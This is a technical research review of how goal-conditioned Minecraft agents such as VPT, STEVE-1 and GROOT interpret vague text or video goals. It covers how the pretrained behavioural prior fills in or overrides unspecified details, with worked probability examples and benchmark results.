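MineCLIP has the same training objective and two further limitations. First, it learned from narration, and a player chopping a birch may well be talking about the house they plan to build. Such pairs of video and speech teach the encoder less about trees than a written description would. Second, its sixteen-frame clips are long enough to show a block breaking but too short to show a player gathering forty logs or leaving an oak standing.

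Lifshitz and colleagues ran a test that gives some idea of which goals get mixed up. They gave STEVE-1 each of eleven goals in turn, including chopping a tree, collecting seeds and looking at the sky, and recorded the closest each episode came to each of the eleven goal vectors. Ideally, episodes with a given goal would come closer to that goal than episodes with any other goal did. When the goals were given as video clips, this held for nine of the eleven. The exceptions were digging, which got mixed up with getting dirt, and swimming, which got mixed up with going underwater.

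These confusions can't be attributed to MineCLIP alone, because the matrix measures whole episodes and so reflects the policy as well. MineCLIP also both supplied the goals and graded the results. When the researchers watched the videos, they found a different set of mix-ups. The agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Only the last of these was also among the confusions in the matrix. The researchers did not see the confusion between digging and dirt, which suggests that MineCLIP's grading caused it, though the two goals also overlap in the game because digging in the ground usually produces dirt. The MineCLIP distances did not show the confusion between wood and leaves that the researchers saw in the videos.

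### How much can a newer embedding carry?

Many recent embedding models build on multimodal language models instead of CLIP-style encoders. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) explains that CLIP-style encoders process text and images independently, which makes it hard to adapt a vector to an instruction, and that they handle relations and long descriptions badly.

*Grounded World Model* by Li and colleagues tests how well such vectors work as goals. The planner received the true outcomes of the twelve candidate movements instead of predicted ones, so it only had to pick the outcome most similar to the instruction. A wrong choice then points to the embedding space, because neither a faulty prediction nor a policy's habits can explain it.

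Each of the 288 tasks named one of four cubes and one of three pictures to put it on. Picking a movement at random would succeed about 8% of the time. With Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers according to *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), the planner solved 93%. With a similar model from another developer, it solved 88%. With the smaller 2B version of the Qwen model, it solved 33%, so building on a language model is evidently not enough if the model is too small. With a CLIP-style video encoder, it solved none.

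Choosing among twelve outcomes requires less than four bits of information (log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6), so a score of 93% does not mean that the vector holds 93% of the instruction. Even these simple instructions were hard to fit into a single vector. With predicted outcomes, the planner succeeded 87% of the time when "pick up" and "place" were embedded as separate instructions, but 73% of the time when the whole sentence was embedded at once.

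In a second simulation, with a banana, a puzzle cube and a bowl on a table, the system handled both negation and a spatial relation. It took the banana in all five trials when asked for the object that is "neither a toy nor a container", and the bowl in all five when asked for the one between the cube and the banana. But the correct object's cosine similarity exceeded the next highest by only 0.094 for the negated request and 0.015 for "between". With the camera on the opposite side, these margins fell to 0.019 and 0.005.

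This success is consistent with Kim and colleagues' argument about negation. The Qwen model also receives the current camera image, so it can identify the banana as the only object that qualifies and produce a vector close to "pick up the banana", which needs no negative amount of toy or container. This works when the exclusion singles out an object in view. It is less clear how a vector could represent "get some wood, but leave the oak by the door", where the exclusion has to hold for the whole errand. None of the study's instructions set an amount or named something to leave undisturbed.

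## Why does the pretrained policy settle what the instruction does not?

A policy still has to act when the goal vector leaves details open. For a policy trained by hindsight relabelling, Bayes' rule shows that the behavioural prior is one factor in the probability of each action. When several actions fit the goal equally well, the prior therefore determines their relative probabilities.

### Habit times fit

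Write o for an observation, a for the action that the player took, and g for the relabelled goal. The cloning loss is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings. A perfectly trained policy therefore gives each action the share it has among players who faced o and went on to reach g. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | o, g) = p(a | o) × p(g | a, o) / p(g | o).

The factor p(a | o) is how often players took the action, whatever came later. This is the behavioural prior. The factor p(g | a, o) is how often the goal followed when they took it, or how well the goal fits the action. The denominator is the same for every action, so

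p(a | o, g) ∝ p(a | o) × p(g | a, o).

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) derived this result in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* for methods that relabel recordings with their outcomes and then imitate them. It implies that the odds of action A against action B are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, the goal's fit with A divided by its fit with B. If the goal fits both equally well, that ratio is 1 and the prior odds are unchanged.

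*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scene in which a player with an axe stands in front of a tree and either chops it or walks past. Suppose the tree is an oak, there are birches further on, and 80% of players chop the oak while 20% walk on. The goal is a clip of a log breaking that doesn't show what kind of tree the log came from, and such a clip follows 30% of the time after either action. Multiplying each action's prior probability by this likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for chopping and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for walking on. The ratio is still 80 to 20, so the prior fills in the choice that the goal leaves open.

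Suppose the user asks for wood "from the birches", and the vector retains enough of this to fit B twice as well as A, at 60% against 30%. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.24 for A and 0.12 for B, so B's probability rises only to one third. The agent chops the oak two times in three, although the goal favours walking on. The prior can override the goal in this way without any error in training.

| How well the goal fits B compared with A | Probability of A | Probability of B |
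|---|---|---|
| Equally well | 80% | 20% |
| Twice as well | 67% | 33% |
| 4 times as well | 50% | 50% |
| 36 times as well | 10% | 90% |

If only 1% of players walked on, the goal would have to fit B 891 times as well to bring B to 90%. Guidance in effect raises the ratio of the fits to a higher power, which can change every row of the table except the first.

A and B here are whole courses of action. A single key press seldom changes what happens ten seconds later, so the goal barely changes how likely that key press is. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If an agent picks them equally often and then learns to imitate only its successes, it will pick the better one 50.5% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to always picking it. But small shifts add up over a sequence. *Incoherence in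 Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) shows that if actions have fixed consequences, applying the rule at each step gives the same distribution as applying it once to the whole sequence.

The encoder or translator may also give different goals the same vector. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a number line whose goal embedding records only the distance to the target. Targets one step to the left and one step to the right have the same embedding, so the agent cannot tell which way to go. The best it can do is average over the goals that share the embedding, much as an uninstructed policy averages over all goals. Hyeon and colleagues distinguish this loss from ordinary modelling error and prove that neither more data nor better training removes it. If "from the birches" and "from the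 oaks" had the same vector, and four in five players in that situation wanted oak, even an ideal policy would go for oak about 80% of the time after either request.

### Where the idealisation fails

Real policies do not exactly match the frequencies in their data. Baker and colleagues found that human players press nothing in 35% of frames, while early versions of their cloned policy were often idle more than 95% of the time. Even after they removed idle frames from the training data, a version that predicted each key separately idled often because it could not represent which keys players press together. When an instruction leaves a choice open, the policy follows its own habits, which may differ from anything people do.

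For STEVE-1, the p(a | o) in the formula describes only the recordings used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was short, so habits that VPT learned from web videos probably persist beyond what the formula predicts. Lifshitz and colleagues saw their agent ignore instructions and follow its prior behaviour. The goal may have fitted the requested behaviour only slightly better than the prior behaviour, or the network may not have learned to respond to the goal as strongly as its data warranted.

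The formula is also undefined for a goal that never occurs in the data, because it divides by p(g | o), which is then zero. The text-to-goal translator can produce such a goal, for instance a vector depicting an oak when the agent is in a desert. The network still produces an action, but which one depends on how it generalises. Similarly, no goal can raise the probability of an action whose prior probability is zero. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) notes that in goal-conditioned learning from fixed recordings, the rule covers only actions that the recordings contain.

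Even a perfectly trained policy with a familiar goal predicts what people typically did when the outcome happened, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe in *You Can't Count on Luck*, but a user who asks for help wants to know a good way to bring the outcome about. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among two gambles and a safe option that always pays 1, and the recorded players chose each a third of the time. Among the recordings that ended with a payoff of 1, the player took the safe option in two thirds and won a gamble that loses 2.5 on average in the other third. An agent that imitates those recordings takes that gamble a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average. More data does not help, because the recordings in which the same gamble lost are labelled with a different payoff.

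The mix of goals in the data also matters. In a navigation task with two destinations, Eysenbach and colleagues requested one nine times as often as the other and repeatedly retrained the agent on its own relabelled attempts. The agent learned a near-optimal route to the common destination but not to the rare one, because p(a | o) pools all the attempts and so favours moves towards the common destination. Their remedy divides the goal-conditioned policy by the pooled one, leaving only how well each action fits the goal, and then multiplies by the distribution of actions the agent took when given that goal.

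This correction improved the median result by just 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks. The improvement was 149% when they skewed the data towards certain actions and 62% when they skewed it towards certain goals. They suggest that existing benchmarks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. Footage of Minecraft's survival mode is unlikely to be close to uniform, because nearly everyone starts by gathering wood.

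The prior also affects the fit, p(g | a, o), which measures how often the goal followed when the recorded players took an action and then carried on in their usual way. The agent may carry on differently. Karwowski and Douglas illustrate this with a mountain race. A ridge path forks, with one branch leading to the finish and the other into a chasm. A forest path always leads to the finish but is slower, and taking it counts as a success 75% of the time. Runners who turn at random succeed half the time on the ridge, so the rule gives the ridge a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 40%. Yet an agent following the rule would always succeed on the ridge, because it would never take the branch that leads into the chasm.

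In Minecraft, if most players who walk past an oak go off exploring, then walking past it is a poor match for a clip of a falling birch, even for an agent that would have gone straight to the birches.

Players also act on information missing from the recording. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a stock trader who knows whether a price is about to rise, and a model trained on records of the trades that leave out that knowledge. Every recorded trade made a profit, so the model predicts a profit whichever way it trades, but its own trades are guesses. Similarly, a Minecraft player may dig in a certain spot because they saw ore there before the recording began, but an agent that copies the digging has no such reason. Douglas and colleagues prove that both this fault and the one in the mountain race shrink when a model repeatedly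 retrains on its own actions, because the data then show what happens when the agent itself acts.

### What reinforcement learning puts in the gap

A reward in reinforcement learning can leave as much open as an instruction does. Baker and colleagues trained VPT further to obtain a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for items needed along the way. Each of the first eight logs earned an eighth of a point, regardless of where it came from.

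Where the reward does not favour any action, another part of the training objective can decide. Researchers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability evenly over actions, so that it keeps trying new ones. Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty,

ρ × KL(pretrained policy, policy in training),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. In their reasoning, an agent that values all its actions equally should imitate the pretrained policy, because people's habits are more likely than random key presses to lead somewhere new.

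The two choices are closely related. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best trade-off between reward and distance from a starting policy π₀ has the same form as the result for goals. With the weight of the penalty written as β, as in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), it is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(reward of a / β).

The exponential reward factor replaces the fit. An entropy bonus is equivalent to the same penalty with a uniform π₀. In the example of the oak and the birches, if both actions earn the same reward, the penalty leaves the odds at 80 to 20, while the bonus makes them 50 to 50. If a higher reward for walking on doubles its exponential factor, the agent walks on 33% of the time under the penalty and 67% under the bonus.

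An entropy bonus would make the agent as likely to take a log from a house as from a tree, if both were equally easy to reach and earned the same reward. A penalty for departing from the recorded players' behaviour would favour the tree, provided that those players seldom dismantled houses. Neither the bonus nor the penalty reflects what a particular user wants.

VPT's penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the textbook version. As Russo explains for a related method, this direction mainly discourages a policy from dropping things it used to do. The exponential formula no longer holds exactly, but when rewards are equal, the best policy is still the pretrained one.

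Starting from a VPT model fine-tuned on videos of the early game, the agent trained with the penalty made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent only ever made the four kinds of item it could make before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think it lost skills such as crafting a wooden pickaxe before those skills had earned any reward.

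An agent trained from random weights with an entropy bonus never learned to collect logs reliably. Breaking a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive frames, which an agent that presses it at random half the time would manage about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. This run lacked both the pretrained weights and the penalty, so it does not show how a pretrained agent would fare with an entropy bonus.

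Baker and colleagues also wanted the reward to outweigh the penalty eventually, so they started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, which lowers it to about 0.03 over roughly 4,000 rounds. Human habits may persist even as such a penalty fades. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that when language models and robot policies learn a new task by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, they tend to reach, among the many solutions, one close to the original policy. The paper measured closeness on the new task, however, so its finding is compatible with VPT losing skills it was not yet using.

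STEVE-1 worked best when it started from a VPT model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Its behavioural prior therefore probably combines the habits of people in web videos with a tendency to collect the items that earned reward, beginning with logs.

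## What do Minecraft agents do when told something vague or unusual?

If a goal has to outweigh habit, an agent should follow requests for things players often do and drift away from requests for things they rarely do. Tests of VPT and STEVE-1 mostly fit this pattern. But some failures reflect a lack of skill. An agent that cannot build a house will fail even if its goal vector fully describes what the user wanted, so its failure is not evidence that habit filled gaps in the goal or overrode it.

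### VPT with captions

Players in web videos often announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues used this narration to give VPT a goal. About 17,000 hours of the videos they collected had closed captions. They cut this footage into 30-second pieces and paired every frame with all the captions from its piece, plus the line before and the line after. An OpenAI text-embedding model turned the text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network processed the vector, and VPT added the result to its features for each frame. The team then fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter VPT on the captioned footage.

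They ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each of seven sentences, phrased as a player would narrate them. One was "I'm going to explore", and the other six were about finding water, chopping wood, collecting seeds, collecting dirt, digging as far as possible and making a house. They also tried to get the agent to gather flowers, hunt and craft particular items.

| Request | What the agent did | Classification |
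|---|---|---|
| Explore; find water | Travelled farther | Followed the request |
| Chop wood; collect seeds; collect dirt; dig | Collected more of the relevant item | Followed the request |
| Make a house | Made no clear progress | Probably lack of skill |
| Gather flowers | Did not respond reliably | Undecided |
| Hunt animals | Did not respond reliably | Undecided |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe when it could make a stone one | Often made the stone one | Override |

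The best evidence that the prior can override an instruction comes from crafting pickaxes. Baker and colleagues gave the agent various materials in a crafting window and told it what to make, but the instruction had no significant effect on what it made. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe, the agent often made a stone one, which is a stronger tool, if it had the materials. They attribute this to the prior probability of what a human player would craft next, since players work up through the tools in a fairly fixed order.

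Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The two recipes differ only in whether the pickaxe's head is made of planks or stone, so an agent that can craft one should be able to craft the other. The request wasn't vague either. But if, say, 95% of players with enough stone make the stone pickaxe, the words would have to be 19 times as likely to accompany a wooden pickaxe as a stone one to make the two equally likely. The captions probably don't provide such a strong signal. Each caption covers at least half a minute of play, and a player who mentions a wooden pickaxe may already be using it to mine stone for a stone one before that stretch ends.

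The experiment does not show why the word "wooden" failed to influence the agent. The text vector may have represented the word weakly, or the policy may not have learned to use it. Baker and colleagues say only that the error happened "often" and do not give a rate.

Flowers and hunting are harder to classify. VPT sometimes picks flowers and hunts animals without an instruction, so it has some skill at both. Baker and colleagues point out that both are less common in the early game than gathering wood, dirt or seeds, and that hunting is much more difficult. A policy learns its habits and skills from the same footage, so if players rarely do something, the policy will rarely attempt it and will have had little practice at it. When a request for a rare activity fails, either habit or lack of skill could usually explain the failure. The pickaxe request avoids this problem because it was unusual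 but called for a familiar skill.

After watching the videos, Baker and colleagues were not convinced that the agent took more steps towards building a house when asked to than it did with other instructions. The agent had half as much time as their contractors. Building a house also starts with gathering materials such as wood, which VPT does anyway, so early progress would be hard to recognise.

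Even the successful requests provide little evidence of how the agent fills in unspecified details. Baker and colleagues measured wood gathering by counting oak logs, because oak is the most common wood. The count shows that "I'm going to chop wood" led to more chopping, but not whether the agent preferred oak to birch.

There is better evidence for a habit of choosing the nearest tree. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied a VPT model that had been trained with reinforcement learning to make diamond pickaxes. With no instruction, it consistently starts an episode by going to the nearest tree, chopping four logs and then crafting. STEVE-1 started from a model of this kind. When asked for wood, it keeps chopping well beyond four logs, so the goal evidently changes how much it gathers. But a request for wood doesn't specify which tree to chop, so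 STEVE-1 probably goes to the nearest one out of the same habit, although neither team tested this.

### How far STEVE-1 follows its instructions

Baker and colleagues considered their captioned agent too weakly steerable to be useful. Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 with both that agent and an uninstructed VPT. The table shows how much STEVE-1 collected, or how far it travelled, when given the relevant text instruction, as multiples of the other two agents' results.

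| Measure | Compared with uninstructed VPT | Compared with captioned VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 |
| Distance | 4.3 | 2.2 |

These are large improvements, especially since STEVE-1 had only two and a half minutes per episode and the captioned agent had five. But the ratios also depend on what VPT does by default. It picks up very little dirt, so an agent that digs on request can easily collect many times as much. It already gathers wood, which leaves less room for improvement. Dividing one column by the other suggests that captions raised dirt collection about 23-fold but wood collection by only about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the two VPT agents came from different versions of the model and had different amounts of time.

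When given a goal unrelated to an item, STEVE-1 collected less of that item than uninstructed VPT did, which is a stronger sign of control. For example, it gathered fewer logs when asked to break a flower. The goal therefore suppressed the habit of gathering wood as well as adding new behaviour. Guidance, which amplifies the goal's effect at run time, probably contributed.

Lifshitz and colleagues also judged success by eye in the episodes with eleven video goals. The three mix-ups they found have different possible explanations.

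When given a video clip as a goal for breaking leaves, the agent broke wood more than leaves. This looks like the pretrained prior overriding the goal. Leaves break much faster than logs, so the agent should not lack the skill, and VPT's reinforcement learning had rewarded logs but not leaves. The text-to-goal translator wasn't at fault, because the goal came from video. But leaves and trunks appear together in most footage of trees, so the goal may also have suited both.

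The agent explored more than it swam, but it may have been following the instruction to swim as well as it could, since an agent that starts on dry land has to find water first. However, VPT also runs around by default, and a success rate cannot show whether an agent is searching for water or exploring aimlessly.

The agent swam more often than it went underwater. An agent usually has to swim before it can dive, so even one that followed an instruction to dive would often swim. It may also have stayed on the surface out of habit or because it was bad at diving. Its position over time would help separate these explanations, but the success rates don't include that.

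The tests used only ten episodes per goal, so small differences between tasks could be due to chance.

The version of STEVE-1 that started from random weights never learned to chop trees, so it failed to bring back wood because it lacked the skill. But being able to chop trees was not enough to make a model do it on request. Lifshitz and colleagues fine-tuned VPT, a pretrained model that could already chop trees, on different amounts of data. The number of logs it collected when asked stayed roughly flat until 60 million frames and then rose rapidly. The extra data seems to have taught the policy when to use that ability.

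An agent can seem to lack a skill when the user has left out a step. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 to build a tower or make planks without first asking for materials, it almost never succeeded. It built a tower in 50% of episodes when they first asked it to gather dirt, and made planks in 70% when they first asked for logs. The agent could do each step but did not infer that it needed to do the first. Gathering wood is one of its habits, but that habit did not supply the missing step.

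### The wrong animal

Lifshitz and colleagues describe overgeneralisation as one of STEVE-1's most common mistakes. When shown a clip of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. This is a reasonable substitute if there is no cow nearby, but if there is one, the agent has gone against part of the stated goal, which is a case of override.

They think this generalisation probably comes from MineCLIP's embeddings. If clips of people hitting cows, pigs and sheep have similar vectors, the policy receives nearly the same goal for all three. The same similarity would also explain why STEVE-1 can often act on a clip even when the exact blocks or items in it are not available.

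The behavioural prior is another possible explanation. Players who want food tend to hit the closest suitable animal, and cows, pigs and sheep all provide meat. Running past a sheep to reach a cow would then be rare in the recordings, so even a vector that clearly represented a cow might not outweigh the habit. VPT does not normally punch animals, so the goal must have caused the agent to hit one, but habit may have determined which one.

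Lifshitz and colleagues also report that these mistakes become less common with more training data, which is evidence that the embedding is not the only cause. MineCLIP did not change as they trained the policy, so if more data makes the agent choose the cow more often, the vector must contain some information about the kind of animal.

However, their example of improvement involves a different mistake. When asked to look up and punch a tree to get a log, an agent trained on less data looked up and punched the air, while one trained on more data walked to a tree first. This shows that the policy learned what to do before looking up, but not that it became better at telling cows from sheep.

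The policy itself may also misidentify what it sees. In Jucys and colleagues' experiment, VPT, which was given no instruction or MineCLIP embedding, mistook a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk and punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes. But the researchers had to contrive the scene by trapping the villager between invisible blocks and placing leaves and logs overhead. When villagers could move freely, they soon ran away and VPT did not keep pursuing them. The result shows that a perceptual error is possible in the cow case, but doesn't show that it is likely.

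A direct test would be to tell the agent to "kill a cow" with a cow and a sheep at equal distances, then repeat the test with the sheep closer. If the agent chose the cow at equal distances but switched to the sheep when it was nearer, habit would be influencing its choice. If it chose both equally often at equal distances, the cause would more likely be the embedding, the policy's vision or a weak connection between them. STEVE-1's list of successes doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it lists "kill a cow" as working when the agent is close to a cow and looking at it. In that position, an agent that hits the nearest animal will usually follow the instruction anyway.

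Researchers would also need many episodes to measure how strong such a tendency is. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table and saw it drop them and go looking for trees. They had to run more than 500 further episodes before it did so again. Lifshitz and colleagues do not report how often STEVE-1 hits the wrong animal, so the cow case shows only that the error occurs.

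### Tasks that judges had to interpret

The MineRL BASALT contest, held in 2021 and 2022, used tasks whose requirements are hard to turn into a score. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes each task as "defined by a paragraph of natural language". According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the organisers chose high-level concepts because a program cannot easily identify them.

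*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reproduces the four task descriptions from the 2022 contest. Agents had to find a cave, build and photograph a "beautiful waterfall", make an animal pen, and add a house to a village in the village's style without harming the village. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks, along with some clarifications. They specified, for instance, that harming the village included attacking villagers, damaging farms and taking animals from existing pens.

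The agents' developers received these descriptions. The baseline, a VPT model that the organisers fine-tuned on the recordings, did not receive the text as a goal. BASALT therefore tests whether developers can turn a vague description into suitable behaviour, and provides little evidence about how a policy interprets a goal embedding.

Judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that did the task better. The resulting ratings averaged 2.43 and 2.17 for two expert humans, 0.73 for the winning team, −0.32 for the VPT baseline and −1.35 for a random agent. According to Milani and colleagues, submissions differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently, so much of the gap to human performance was due to lack of skill.

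*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports judges' answers to more specific questions about the waterfall task. The winning team's agent made waterfalls at a rate close to that of humans but did poorly at choosing a location and taking a good picture. A test that checked only for a waterfall would have missed these weaknesses. The agent combined hand-written rules with trained detectors, including one for mountain tops, which means its developers had made many of the choices that the description left open. So its poor locations are not evidence that VPT's habits determined those choices.

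When an agent leaves the village unharmed, it is particularly easy to assume that it is following the instruction not to harm it. Milani and colleagues expected even a random agent to do well on this requirement, because an agent that achieves almost nothing also does very little damage.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Newer agents can follow instructions phrased in a wider range of ways. *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple goal vector with a multimodal language model that receives the instruction, the current frame and a summary of what the agent has done. In one example, the instruction was "I need some iron ores, what should I do?" The captioned VPT and STEVE-1 failed, but the new agent got the ore.

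In a broader test, a separate planning model first broke loosely worded requests into smaller goals. With GPT-4V as the planner, the new policy made torches in 75% of attempts, compared with 66% for STEVE-1 and 11% for captioned VPT. For rails, the figures were 47%, 10% and 0%. The new policy made a golden shovel, a diamond pickaxe and a compass in 13% to 17% of attempts, while the two older policies never made any of them.

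Better language understanding is only part of the explanation. The requested items all require mining, and the new policy was also better at a simple mining task, where it collected 25.7 blocks of stone compared with 3.2 for STEVE-1. With a plain GPT-4V planner, STEVE-1 failed at iron, gold and diamond tasks even when the requests weren't loosely worded, so its zero scores could reflect a lack of skill. Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the role of language. When they replaced the language model with a Transformer-XL, the kind of network used in VPT, success fell on the three hardest requests.

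The new policy may also retain some behaviour from older models. Li and colleagues trained it partly on 25,000 videos of STEVE-1 carrying out instructions, after discarding failed and overly slow attempts. If STEVE-1 usually went to the nearest tree, the new policy would have learned this as part of what "chop a tree" means. Training also penalised it for departing from VPT's uninstructed predictions. It can therefore respond to a wider range of sentences and still fill in some missing details as VPT would.

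Other designs make the target more explicit. Seo and Yoon train their agent to find an object in its own Minecraft world that matches one marked in a picture from another. The picture identifies the kind of object before one comes into view, but the agent still has to choose if several match.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 723 deliberately underspecified building instructions, such as "Build a stone arch bridge." The models wrote code to place the blocks rather than using a policy like VPT. The best model, GPT-5 mini, met every applicable pass-or-fail requirement on 39.6% of tasks. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering managed about 90% on a 25-task subset. The benchmark accepts any structure that meets its criteria, so these failures mostly show a lack of skill and do not show whether the models filled in the remaining details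 as a user would want. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Lee and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced different results when only the verb changed between "build", "create" and "construct", which people would normally treat as equivalent requests. These models chose more accurate materials and shapes when told to "construct". They may associate the word with more technical text, but the test does not establish the cause.

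Developers can also decide in advance how an agent should handle missing details. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minecraft companion, built on GPT-4o, that follows a template for each kind of task. If a player asks for a pickaxe and several are available, the companion asks which one to bring. It fills in other details with defaults, such as searching for trees within 100 blocks. In sessions with eight experienced players, it failed at 71 of 216 subtasks. The problems included faulty code, inventory handling and navigation, so here too lack of skill explains many failures.

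The template makes the choice of defaults visible. In the example "collect 20 oak logs", the companion asks whether there are known oak trees nearby, and the player's answer reduces the search radius from 100 blocks to 10. The plan then sends the agent to the nearest tree. The companion doesn't ask which trees to spare, so a player who wanted to keep the oak by their door would have to say so.

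## Does showing a video remove the ambiguity?

A user who finds "get some wood" too vague could show the agent a clip instead. Suppose the clip shows a player walking past an oak, chopping a birch with an iron axe and picking up three logs. It shows the kind of tree, the tool and the amount, which the words left open. But the user may care about only one of these details, or none, and may have recorded a birch because one was nearby. Unlike a sentence, a clip has to show some kind of tree, and nothing in it marks which details are requirements.

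A clip contains more detail than a sentence but less information about which details matter. Exclusions are hard to show. A player who walks past an oak may be sparing it or may just prefer birch, and the clip would look the same either way. Amounts are also uncertain. If a clip ends after the player collects three logs, three may be the goal, or the recording may just have stopped there.

In practice, agents often do better with clips than with text. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that STEVE-1 did because a clip shows the desired behaviour more precisely, and because the text-to-goal translator may lose some of a sentence's meaning. It also helped that they could choose from many clips, which a user with a single recording can't do. For each task, they searched a tenth of their gameplay data for the clips closest to a written description, then picked by hand one that clearly showed someone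 completing the task.

### Details nobody asked for

STEVE-1 usually needed a separate request for materials before it could build a tower. After 60 million frames of training, however, it sometimes gathered logs without that request and then built a small tower. Lifshitz and colleagues think this happened because their clip for the task shows a tower made of logs. The instruction "build a tower" doesn't mention a material, but the clip had to show one, and that detail would lead the agent to collect something to build with.

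The clip showed logs, but the agent did not treat that material as a strict requirement. When the researchers had it gather dirt before they switched it to the tower goal, it built the tower from dirt. That suits a user who wants any tower, but not one who chose the clip because it showed logs.

The extra detail did harm when clips showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, because they led STEVE-1 to avoid breaking blocks. A person would recognise the start of mining, because they know why players hit blocks. For STEVE-1, shifting the clip by 0.4 seconds was enough to change the apparent instruction from leaving a block whole to breaking it.

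### Learning a goal from a whole clip

STEVE-1's clips last 0.8 seconds and mostly show an outcome. Cai and colleagues (2023) built GROOT, a Minecraft agent, to follow clips that also show how to reach it. They point out that a picture of a finished house does not show how to build it. GROOT's clips have 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play.

GROOT consists of a video encoder and a policy, which the researchers trained together from scratch instead of starting from VPT. The encoder turns a whole clip into a goal embedding, g. The policy receives g and the frames so far, and predicts the player's actions in that same clip. No one has to label the recordings, because each one serves as both the instruction and the behaviour to imitate.

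Without a restriction, the encoder could simply store the player's movements in g. The loss therefore has two parts:

−Σ log π(action | frames so far, g) + 0.01 × Σ KL(q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | frames so far)).

The first part is the usual cloning loss. In the second, q is the distribution over goals that the encoder produces from the whole clip, and p is the distribution that another encoder predicts from the earlier frames alone. The KL term penalises information in g that can't be predicted from the earlier frames.

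If a player with an axe stands in front of a tree, the goal embedding g needs to record whether they chop it or walk past. It doesn't need to record where the tree is, because that is in the policy's observations. There is also little need for it to record what players nearly always do in that situation, because the policy can predict that without g. The KL term thus tends to make the encoder leave common habits out of g, and the policy supplies them instead.

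To test the KL term's effect, Cai and colleagues trained a version without it. Over ten episodes per task, the version with the term collected about twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood. Both tasks require finding things in unfamiliar terrain. The term made no significant difference in shooting a bow, which doesn't require such a search. These results fit the idea that the term removes details of the place where the clip was recorded.

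The longer clips can convey how to do something, which STEVE-1's clips often could not. In one test, the agent had to dig down to the depth where diamonds are common and then tunnel horizontally. Given one clip for each stage, GROOT stayed at the right depth and found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts. STEVE-1 soon ended up at the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world and found none, even though the researchers tried various clips. STEVE-1's clips last only 0.8 seconds, and a tunnel probably looks much the same over that time whether or not the player is staying level.

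A clip can also contain two activities. Cai and colleagues joined a clip of tree chopping to one of hunting, and the embedding of the combined clip fell between those of the originals. With this goal, GROOT gathered wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, achieving about 60% as much as with a clip of the single activity. The researchers see a benefit in letting the policy do whichever task suits its surroundings, but a user might have meant "wood first, then meat" or "hunt only if you come across an animal". The researchers measured wood only in the forest and kills only on the plain, so the test does not show how the agent would divide its time if both were possible.

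Cai and colleagues acknowledge that GROOT is "quite sensitive to the selection of reference videos". They attribute this to training without labels, which doesn't ensure that the goal embedding g captures what a person would see as the point of a clip. For example, some tree-chopping clips had embeddings close to those of crop-harvesting clips, possibly because players repeatedly use the attack button in both.

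The main results do not measure this sensitivity because the team used only the clip that best matched each task description, after three players had recorded two clips each per task. Even with these clips, GROOT's usual behavior sometimes interfered with the task. When asked to make obsidian, it also tended to wander. The researchers regard this as a bias from training and reduced it at run time.

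### Why the loss does not determine what the vector means

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GROOT-2*, call this problem latent space ambiguity. Encoders that store very different things can achieve a similar loss. To compare them, the researchers use the ratio

R = BC / (BC + KL),

where BC is the cloning loss and KL is the penalty on information in the goal.

When R is close to 0, the vector determines nearly every action. The policy reproduces the recording almost perfectly but incurs a large KL penalty. The researchers call this mechanical imitation and illustrate it with a clip of a player digging for diamonds. In a different cave, an agent that copies the player's movements falls into lava, while one that has understood the aim goes around it.

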